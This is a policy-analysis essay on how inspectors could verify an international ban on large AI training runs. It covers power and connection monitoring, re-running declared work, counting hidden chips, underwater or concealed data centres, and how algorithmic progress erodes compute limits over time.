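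False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real data centre. If each of 100,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised them together. This would work well for detecting a prohibited run on tens of thousands of chips, but much less well for the small runs that MIRI's low limit would also prohibit.

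Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data passing through it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, from which they couldn't reconstruct the data. They could later pick some hashes at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secured facility, which would check that the data match the hashes and the declared work.

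The design splits the light in an optical cable so that the owner can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor the other made, which would matter a great deal between the United States and China. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. It is meant to stop the owner from secretly sending out the results of prohibited training, but it would not stop the training itself. It works only if inspectors can be sure that the building has no other connection.

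### Limiting the connections between chips

When thousands of chips train a model, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its parameters. Answering customers' questions requires much less communication, because a small group of chips can run a copy of the model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing data centres into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would examine the wiring and watch it with cameras, without needing to see any code.

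The method could fail if engineers learned to train large models over slow connections, and they are making progress on this. It could also block permitted services, since images and video require far more data than text.

How useful it is to restrict the size of chip groups depends on the ban's threshold. A group of 128 H100s would need about 600 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but only seven months to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. To keep a group below MIRI's limit for all fifteen years, inspectors would have to restrict it to five H100s, fewer than a normal server holds.

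### Re-running samples of declared work

An owner can keep a detailed record of a training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose some intervals at random and use a secured computer to repeat the training from one saved copy and check whether it produces the next. They can check the answers a model gives customers in a similar way. The inspectors' side would supply and guard the computer's chips, while the owner would control what information left the room. Ideally the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Three of the eight proposals include this method.

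Suppose that a data centre with 100,000 H100s reports a year of work, divided into equal segments, and that 0.1% of the segments are false. The false part amounts to 100 H100-years, enough to exceed MIRI's limit. If a fraction f of segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 300 checks the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. With 3,000 checks it is 95%.

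| Share of segments that is false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula to choose how many hashes to check. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks, where f is the violation's share of the total work. For a given f, the number of checks doesn't depend on how much work the data centre does, but a violation of a given size is a smaller share of a larger total, so it takes more checks to find. If 80 H100-years of false work could be anywhere among the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would need about 750,000 checks a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take up 80% of the example data centre's year, and two checks would have a 96% chance of finding it.

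The formula assumes that the owner can't predict which segments inspectors will choose, and that a check always detects a false one. It also ignores false alarms. Repeating the same calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow for some difference. If an honest segment failed the check one time in a thousand, 3,000 checks would produce three failures on average, and an honest owner would be as likely as the cheat in the example to fail at least once. Inspectors would therefore have to repeat failed checks and ask for explanations before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues think random variation can be controlled with little overhead when a model is answering questions. In some training experiments, the variation was also small compared with the signs of a violation.

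Re-running shows that the owner did the declared work, but not that the chips did nothing else. To rule out other work, inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, or with what they seem to have done based on sensor readings. Neither figure is precise. Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to about 90%. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore take 1.5 × 10²⁵, a difference of five times MIRI's limit.

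### Security features in the chip

A chip could also record its own work. A feature called secure boot lets it start only with approved basic software, which could log what the chip does and sign the log with a secret key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, keeps code and data encrypted while an approved program tests them. Together, these features would give inspectors the most direct evidence of what a chip did while protecting the owner's secrets.

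The difficulty is that each government would have to trust chip features that the other country's companies might have designed or made. Even if no government tampers with them, flaws are common. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

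Scher and Thiergart therefore favour putting a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, with both inside a box that disables the chip if someone opens it. This could be added to existing chips, but both sides would still have to trust the processor and the box.

In at least one small practical trial before mid-2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test the safety of AI models confidentially. Anthropic wanted the trial to succeed, so the result is weak evidence of how the technology would perform against a government determined to cheat.

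### Certainty and permitted use

Inspectors can verify that a chip is off without knowing anything about its workload, but to verify that a running chip does only permitted work, they have to account for nearly all of its time. If they can't account for 1% of the work at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that is equivalent to 1,000 chips running unchecked. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁷. Existing methods, used together, might therefore let data centres keep running under a high threshold. Under MIRI's lower threshold, owners would probably have to switch off most of their chips or let inspectors see almost everything.

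Switching off declared data centres would be expensive. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $30,000, so 100,000 idle ones would be $3 billion of unused equipment, not counting the buildings or the lost services. Some of those services may be critical by the time a ban begins. Under MIRI's treaty, hardware would be powered off only where other checks can't provide enough assurance. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and argue that methods which let permitted work continue would increase political support.

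The cost would also give governments more reason to leave the ban openly. Shutdown would barely delay a government that left, because it could break the seals and turn the chips back on.

If a ban began in 2028, governments could use inspectors and shutdowns from the start. Power monitoring and connection limits might also be ready by then if governments began serious work on them now. Re-running and secure processors could take until the early 2030s, so the first years would need the most shutdowns or the most intrusive inspections, which governments might accept while they were still frightened. As the other methods became reliable, governments could reopen more data centres, though inspectors would then have far more running chips to check.

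## Finding hidden chips and hidden data centres

Inspectors can monitor or seal a data centre only if they know where it is. A state could leave some of its chips out of its declaration when a ban began, and tracking new production would never reveal them. Inspectors would have to estimate how many chips there were, subtract the declared ones and look for the rest.

### Counting the chips that already exist

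Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to a named company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The count seems to be in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which uses H100-equivalents, implies a similar world total of about 22 million. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted physical chips and put 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025.

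A ban that began in 2028 would have to cover a much larger stock of chips. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's team, assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the stock grew at a steady rate from 20 million to that figure, it would be about 90 million at the start of 2028.

Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A treaty would oblige the named companies to declare the other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

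Kokotajlo's team are more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that they expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are easy to see and companies such as Nvidia and TSMC keep sales records. The team think a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% of chips left untracked is close to the top of that range. They are 80% confident in the range, provided that the United States carries out their policies competently.

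Outsiders don't yet know China's stock nearly that precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent studies that each estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a total of about 2 million. The difference is more than twice the missing 1.5%. ChinaTalk expects its figure to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, partly because nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies use remotely.

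Inspectors with access to company accounts could count chips much more accurately than researchers working from public sources, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and TSMC knows how many it has made. For Huawei's chips, however, American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records or estimate the total from purchases of memory and equipment.

### What the missing chips could do

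If 1.5% of today's stock stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, they could do about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. They would take a little over three months to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, and a little over two hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. The same percentage of the larger 2028 stock would be more than a million chips.

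A state that gathered 300,000 H100s in one place would make them easier to find, because they need at least 300 megawatts (MW) of electricity. It could instead spread them over thirty sites of 10,000 chips each, but then it would have to train a model over slow connections between them or settle for smaller training runs.

The chips would gradually fail. The H100 has been on sale only since 2022, so nobody has fifteen years of data on how often it fails. Two figures in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) give a rough range. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed near Orkney for two years and lost less than 1% of them, about an eighth of the rate on land. The rate on land was therefore up to about 4% a year, although these were ordinary servers without graphics chips like the H100.

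The other figure comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If every interruption had permanently destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of 16% a year. The true rate must have been lower, because faulty network links caused some of the interruptions and engineers can often fix a fault by cleaning or reconnecting a part.

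| Chips that fail each year | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 247,000 | 201,000 | 164,000 |
| 10% | 179,000 | 106,000 | 62,000 |
| 16% | 127,000 | 53,000 | 22,000 |

The table covers an owner who starts with 303,000 hidden chips and can't replace any. Even at the highest failure rate, the chips would do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over the fifteen years, twenty times the higher limit. Failures would probably become more common as the chips aged, but the owner could keep some switched off as spares. Wear would do little to stop a project that started early, but it would hinder a state that used its chips elsewhere and began a secret project only in the ban's last years.

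Chip failures would also give cheats an excuse. If 4% of the world's 20.2 million chips broke every year, owners would report about 800,000 dead chips a year, more than twice as many as the missing 1.5%. A company could claim that chips it had hidden before the ban had gone to a scrapyard, and inspectors would have no way to check. Once the ban was in force, inspectors could insist on seeing every dead chip before it left the register.

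### How size affects detection

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how hard it would be to find data centres of four sizes. The table summarises their findings for sites not deliberately hidden, and adds how long a site of each size would take to reach the lowest and highest limits in the proposals.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Satellites | Electricity records | Human sources | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
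|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (100 MW) | Clearly visible | Very large, constant demand | Many workers, suppliers and permits | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Usually visible from the cooling equipment | Noticeable, but similar to some factories | Fewer workers and documents | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Looks like a hospital or hotel | Similar to thousands of other sites | Few workers | 1 month | 80 years |
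| 100 (100 kW) | Fits in a 12-metre container | Similar to millions of businesses | Perhaps a handful of people | 10 months | 800 years |

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it releases 10 MW of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A 1 MW site can use the air-cooled chillers found on supermarkets and offices, and a 100 kW site can use ordinary air-conditioning units.

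Evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on results from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Missing four out of four is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from zero to 60%, so the results can't show at what size satellites stop being useful. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

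A program of this kind also has to avoid wrongly flagging too many buildings. If inspectors applied it to five million commercial buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have 5,000 buildings to investigate, possibly in a country that limited where they could go. Electricity records could shorten the list, because data centres use almost as much power at night as during the day. But so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 MW, and a government could claim that a hidden data centre was a cryptocurrency mine.

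Getting electricity records also requires the local power company's cooperation, and a state can avoid creating them by running its own generators. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the country's airspace. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling machinery could help confirm that a suspected underground site exists, but someone would have to place them nearby. Monitoring internet traffic wouldn't reveal much, because the heaviest communication in a training run stays inside the data centre.

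The power needed per chip is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kW for each H100, including its share of the rest of the server, while Teague and colleagues estimate 1.5 to 2 kW. On the higher estimates, a 10 MW site would hold only 5,000 to 7,000 H100s, so satellites could find somewhat smaller clusters than the table suggests. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so satellites could miss clusters with more computing power.

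Deliberate concealment makes all of these figures less certain. A builder could put the cooling equipment indoors, dig the site into a hillside or move into an old factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000. No published experiment has tested any of these methods against someone trying to defeat them.

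With a high threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors only have to find large sites, because any site too small for satellites to find would need more than eight years to reach the threshold. Under MIRI's lower limit, they would have to find a cluster the size of a shipping container within ten months. MIRI's proposal seems to depend on bringing nearly all chips under control at the start, since nobody could reliably find small clusters afterwards.

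### Underwater data centres

A state could also try to hide its chips under the sea, where cooling is easy and the equipment is invisible from above. Teague and colleagues studied whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s this way. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, which one submarine power cable could supply. It would consist of 75 to 100 steel pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. The Chinese company Highlander already runs small commercial pods near the island of Hainan, but nobody has built anything close to this size underwater.

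Repairs would be the hardest part. Meta's 419 interruptions averaged one every three hours, and technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a component and plugging it back in. In current designs, they would have to raise the whole pod to do that. A rich state could install many spare chips and connections, but training would still take longer and cost much more.

Once the pods were running, they would be hard to detect. Water flowing past them would warm by roughly

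P ÷ (c × v × w × h),

where P is the heat released each second, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site, and h is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. For 200 MW, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C. Sea temperatures naturally vary by at least that much, and coastal currents usually flow faster. In a calm lake the water might warm by 0.7°C or more, which would be easier to notice.

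Microphones could detect the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km. They would therefore usually have to be inside the suspected country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar to identify a data centre. The treaty would have to give them the right to do that.

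Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. These are all estimates, since nobody has built such a site or tried to find one.

Teague and colleagues conclude that other hiding places would suit a cheat better than the ocean. Technicians can work normally in a mine, and an ordinary industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract no attention. Inspectors who spent much of their budget searching the oceans would probably be looking in the wrong place.

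### The secret project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* contains the most detailed public attempt to estimate how far a hidden project could get. In a supplement on secret projects, Kokotajlo's team estimate how many chips China could divert before a deal and how fast a project with so little compute could advance. Their median estimate for the diversion is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. In the scenario branch that follows a Chinese secret project, they use about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world's stock at the time.

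Astral Codex Ten reports that the secret project in that branch would need more than a decade to reach the rapid self-improvement that could give China a decisive advantage. The scenario's timeline seems to put superintelligence at about 2044, fourteen years after the deal takes full effect. Without any deal, companies in the same scenario reach superintelligence in 2031, so readers asked why a secret project would need more than ten years to do one year's work.

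Kokotajlo's team answered that progress depends mainly on compute, and that the project would have about a thirtieth of what a leading company had before the deal. One year's work would take thirty years if progress were proportional to compute, and about five and a half if it followed the square root of compute. The scenario's fourteen years lie between the two, and nobody has good evidence for the exact relationship. The project could also use better algorithms that others publish, which is why Plan A gets most of its progress from more compute and tries to slow research on algorithms.

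Wear would probably delay it further. If 10% of the chips failed each year and China couldn't replace them, about 174,000 of the original 500,000 would still work after ten years.

Kokotajlo's team say their members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. In the scenario, they are confident by 2040 that no such project exists, because better lie detectors and verification technology are available. Without those tools, they still think others would very likely discover a project of this size, but they are less sure.

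Some readers thought the team had underestimated the temptation to cheat. One wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that a secret project was much more likely than 10%, since China would gain from slowing the United States even if the project achieved nothing. That is a good reason for China to sign the deal but a weaker reason to cheat, because if the slowdown were the main benefit, China would have more to lose from an illegal project that ended the deal.

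The estimate also applies imperfectly to a strict ban. Under Plan A the permitted AI systems keep improving, so a project on smuggled chips "couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects", according to Rodriguez and Cox. Under a strict ban the permitted systems would stay much the same, so even a slow secret project could have the most advanced AI in the world after a few years. But a ban that restricted research would give the project fewer published discoveries to copy, and might leave fewer chips for it to steal.

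### How long secret nuclear sites stayed hidden

Governments have tried for decades to hide nuclear facilities from foreign intelligence services. The table gives approximate dates for five well-known cases. For the Iranian sites, it uses the date the public learned of them, though Western intelligence services probably knew earlier.

| Site or programme | Work began | Outsiders identified it | Years hidden | How they learned of it |
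|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | August 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group named the site |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 | Western intelligence services |
| Syria's reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 | Early 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence reportedly copied photographs from an official's computer |
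| North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon | 2009 | November 2010 | 1.5 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

The five stayed hidden for about four years on average. Satellites helped confirm several of them, but usually couldn't show what was inside. Satellites had photographed the building that held the centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched places in the world, but outside analysts didn't know what it contained until North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker and his colleagues in. Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a site that international inspectors visited regularly.

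The average of four years is probably too optimistic, because the table leaves out sites that nobody has found. North Korea's suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, may have stayed hidden much longer. Independent analysts date its construction to the early 2000s and identified it publicly in 2018, although American intelligence had reportedly known about it for years. Including it at sixteen years would raise the average to about six.

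A hidden data centre would be easier to find than these sites in some ways and harder in others. It would use more electricity than a centrifuge plant and need chips that a register might show to be missing. But it would have no nuclear material to leave traces that inspectors could find by wiping surfaces, and its equipment would look the same as the equipment in thousands of legal data centres.

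Even a small chance of discovery each year adds up over a long ban, just as repeated checks of declared work do.

| Chance of discovery each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Some secret sites are easier to find than others, so an average yearly chance of discovery overstates how many would be found over fifteen years. The five nuclear cases imply an average of about 20%, which would make discovery within fifteen years almost certain if it applied to every site. But the easier sites are found first, and the rest are harder to find. Suppose that half of all secret sites have a 30% chance of discovery each year and the other half have only 2%. The average is 16%, and if every site had that chance, 93% would be found within fifteen years. With the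 split, only 63% would be found, because most of the well-hidden half would stay hidden.

If other states took four years on average to find a secret project, a one-year project would finish undiscovered nearly 80% of the time, and a ten-year project less than 10% of the time. With an average of six years, those figures rise to about 85% and 20%. Other states would therefore probably find a project as slow as the one in *AI 2040* before it finished, though they would still have to stop it. If better algorithms cut the work to a year or two, the project would probably finish before they found it.

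## How falling compute needs weaken a ban over time

Governments would sign a ban to prevent certain AI capabilities, but the ban limits compute because inspectors can count chips and FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find better training methods and data, a trend known as algorithmic progress. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore allows a more capable model each year, even if nobody breaks it.

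*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes two consequences of falling compute needs. Governments have to lower the compute limit in monitored data centres once a permitted training run can produce something dangerous. Dangerous runs also eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which seems right because nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

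### How fast compute needs fall

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. The study used a formula relating a model's error to its parameter count and amount of training data, and estimated how much less of both was needed, as methods improved, to reach the same error. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the study covers 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on the main training run.

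Ho later tried another method with different co-authors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To find out what compute alone contributes, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because each family shares the same methods and data. Capability rose by 0.168 points, on average, each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). Among leading models, better methods and data added 0.297 points a year at a fixed amount of compute. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take

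e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much, so compute needs fell about sixfold a year. But the plausible range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The result depends on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the researchers can't explain the difference.

MIRI estimates that the compute a later developer needs to match an earlier one's results fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. This estimate includes post-training. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a follower can train on a stronger model's output. Newer models may also score well on old tests because the questions have leaked into their training data. A country copying a leader would benefit from this faster rate, but under a ban the leaders would stop producing better models to copy.

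Most other estimates are near the low end. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derived a rate of 3.5 times a year (95% interval roughly 2 to 37) from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that changing some statistical assumptions could move estimates almost tenfold. It adds that much of the gain may come from better data. If so, a research ban that covered only algorithms would miss a large part of the progress.

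### How long a fixed limit would last

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs C FLOP when a ban starts, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. It reaches the ban's limit, L, after

t = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(g)

years. If C is 10²⁷ and L is MIRI's 10²⁴, the requirement has to fall by a factor of 1,000. That takes about 6 years at 3 times a year, 17 years at 1.5 times and 26 years at 1.3 times. To keep the requirement above 10²⁴ FLOP for fifteen years, a ban has to hold progress below 1,000^(1/15), or about 1.6 times a year.

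The starting figure of 10²⁷ is an assumption, so the table varies it.

| Compute needed when the ban starts | Years to reach 10²⁴ at 6 times a year | At 3 times | At 1.5 times | At 1.3 times | Fastest progress that keeps it above 10²⁴ for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 | 4.2 | 11 | 18 | 1.4 times a year |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.9 | 6.3 | 17 | 26 | 1.6 times a year |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 5.1 | 8.4 | 23 | 35 | 1.8 times a year |
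| 10³⁰ FLOP | 7.7 | 13 | 34 | 53 | 2.5 times a year |

The rate at which compute needs fall matters more than their starting level. Even if superintelligence needed 10³⁰ FLOP at first, a reduction by a factor of three each year would bring it within MIRI's limit before the fifteen years were over.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the compute superintelligence requires to the limit, so proposals with higher limits have smaller safety margins. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is far easier to verify than one of 10²⁴, but it leaves no margin if superintelligence needs 10²⁷ FLOP when the ban starts.

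Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, and MIRI's draft allows this. But if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, keeping a thousandfold margin would mean cutting the limit from 10²⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP over fifteen years. A single H100 could do that much computation in three minutes. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, the final limit would be about two months' work for one H100. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the limit drops, searches for hidden chips will stop working first, while controls on chip factories and declared data centres will last longer.

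The fastest extrapolations are hard to believe. If the compute needed to train superintelligence fell by a factor of three every year, then after fifteen years one H100 could do it in two days. Progress might well slow down before then, but Scher and colleagues point out that humans learn from far less data than current AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

### Whether limits on compute would slow research

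Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a ban would slow algorithmic progress somewhat. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only 8 H100 GPUs. A quarter needed almost no compute, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

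The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 could do in about a day. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold. MIRI's treaty would leave researchers more room than Barnett's caps, since anyone could train models below 10²² FLOP and keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring.

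The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in large models, so these innovations took more compute than it records. The compute needed for new innovations is also growing. Excluding those that needed almost none, the experiments used about 2.5 times as much each year, and on that trend the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban might therefore slow future research more than the same limits would have slowed past research, although researchers with little compute would probably learn to use it more carefully.

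*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also notes evidence that past progress mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version of its model, better algorithms are useless without the compute to exploit them, so capabilities stop improving soon after compute stops growing. If something like this is true, the usual estimates exaggerate how fast compute needs would fall near a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But researchers limited to small training runs might concentrate on improving those runs, which would help anyone trying to evade the ban.

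The next table shows how fast compute needs could keep falling, as a share of the earlier pace, before a ban failed. At half the earlier pace, a fall that used to take one year takes two.

| Share of the earlier pace that continues | Years from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ if the earlier pace was 3 times a year | If it was 6 times | If it was 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Half | 13 | 7.7 | 5 |
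| A quarter | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| A tenth | 63 | 39 | 25 |

A ban has to stop about 58% of progress if compute needs were falling by a factor of 3 each year beforehand, and about 74% if they were falling by a factor of 6. If limits on compute stopped half of progress, in line with Barnett's count of innovations, they would fall slightly short in the first case and far short in the second. This comparison is rough because the innovations weren't equally valuable. A ban would also reduce funding for research, because companies could no longer use the results to train larger models. But they would still want to run existing models more cheaply, and some methods for doing that also make training cheaper.

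### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's treaty would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or evade the limits, and better design and manufacturing of AI chips. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

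To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. Scher and colleagues also mention financial incentives for researchers who lose their jobs, and cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

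How feasible it is to monitor AI researchers depends on how many people could make a useful discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview that many people regularly. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a project using a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses monitoring, as Barnett notes, and a government would struggle to prove that it had no classified programme.

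Research bans also restrict free inquiry, and their legal basis in the United States is uncertain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. AI research would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, because universities around the world teach it and much of it overlaps with ordinary statistics and software engineering. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even strict hardware controls wouldn't stop progress, but adds that governments rarely try to monitor algorithmic research because doing so is politically and practically difficult.

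A research ban could also hinder the safety work that the treaty is meant to allow time for, since methods that make AI more reliable often make it more capable too. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions. The arithmetic above mostly supports their argument.

Even a research ban that some people broke could slow progress a great deal, because most researchers obey the law and want to publish. Ending open publication would also stop ideas from spreading between countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a country that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. That figure is based on the model's assumptions, not measurement, but a follower with nobody to copy would advance more slowly. Nobody seems to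 have estimated how much a research ban would slow progress overall, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work.

### AI systems that do research

Rules for human researchers achieve much less once AI systems can do the research. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing systems could contribute much to building superintelligence. A ban that began in 2028 would leave people with much more capable systems, and Barnett reports that companies are racing to automate AI research.

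Governments would then have to monitor what people used AI for, as well as what they trained. Use is harder to monitor than training, because a model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, so a company couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Inspectors could restrict chips to approved models or check the chips' workloads for signs of AI research, but either would require much closer access to data centres.

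AIs that do research would still need compute for experiments, so a ban would slow them too. But a project that relied on them would need fewer people, so interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less about it. The research restrictions are therefore much more likely to work if a ban starts before AI can do most of the research.

### Better and cheaper hardware

Better chips make each FLOP cheaper and let the same computing power fit into a smaller building, though they don't reduce the number of FLOP a model needs. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Barnett (2025) estimates 1.3-fold a year for AI training hardware.

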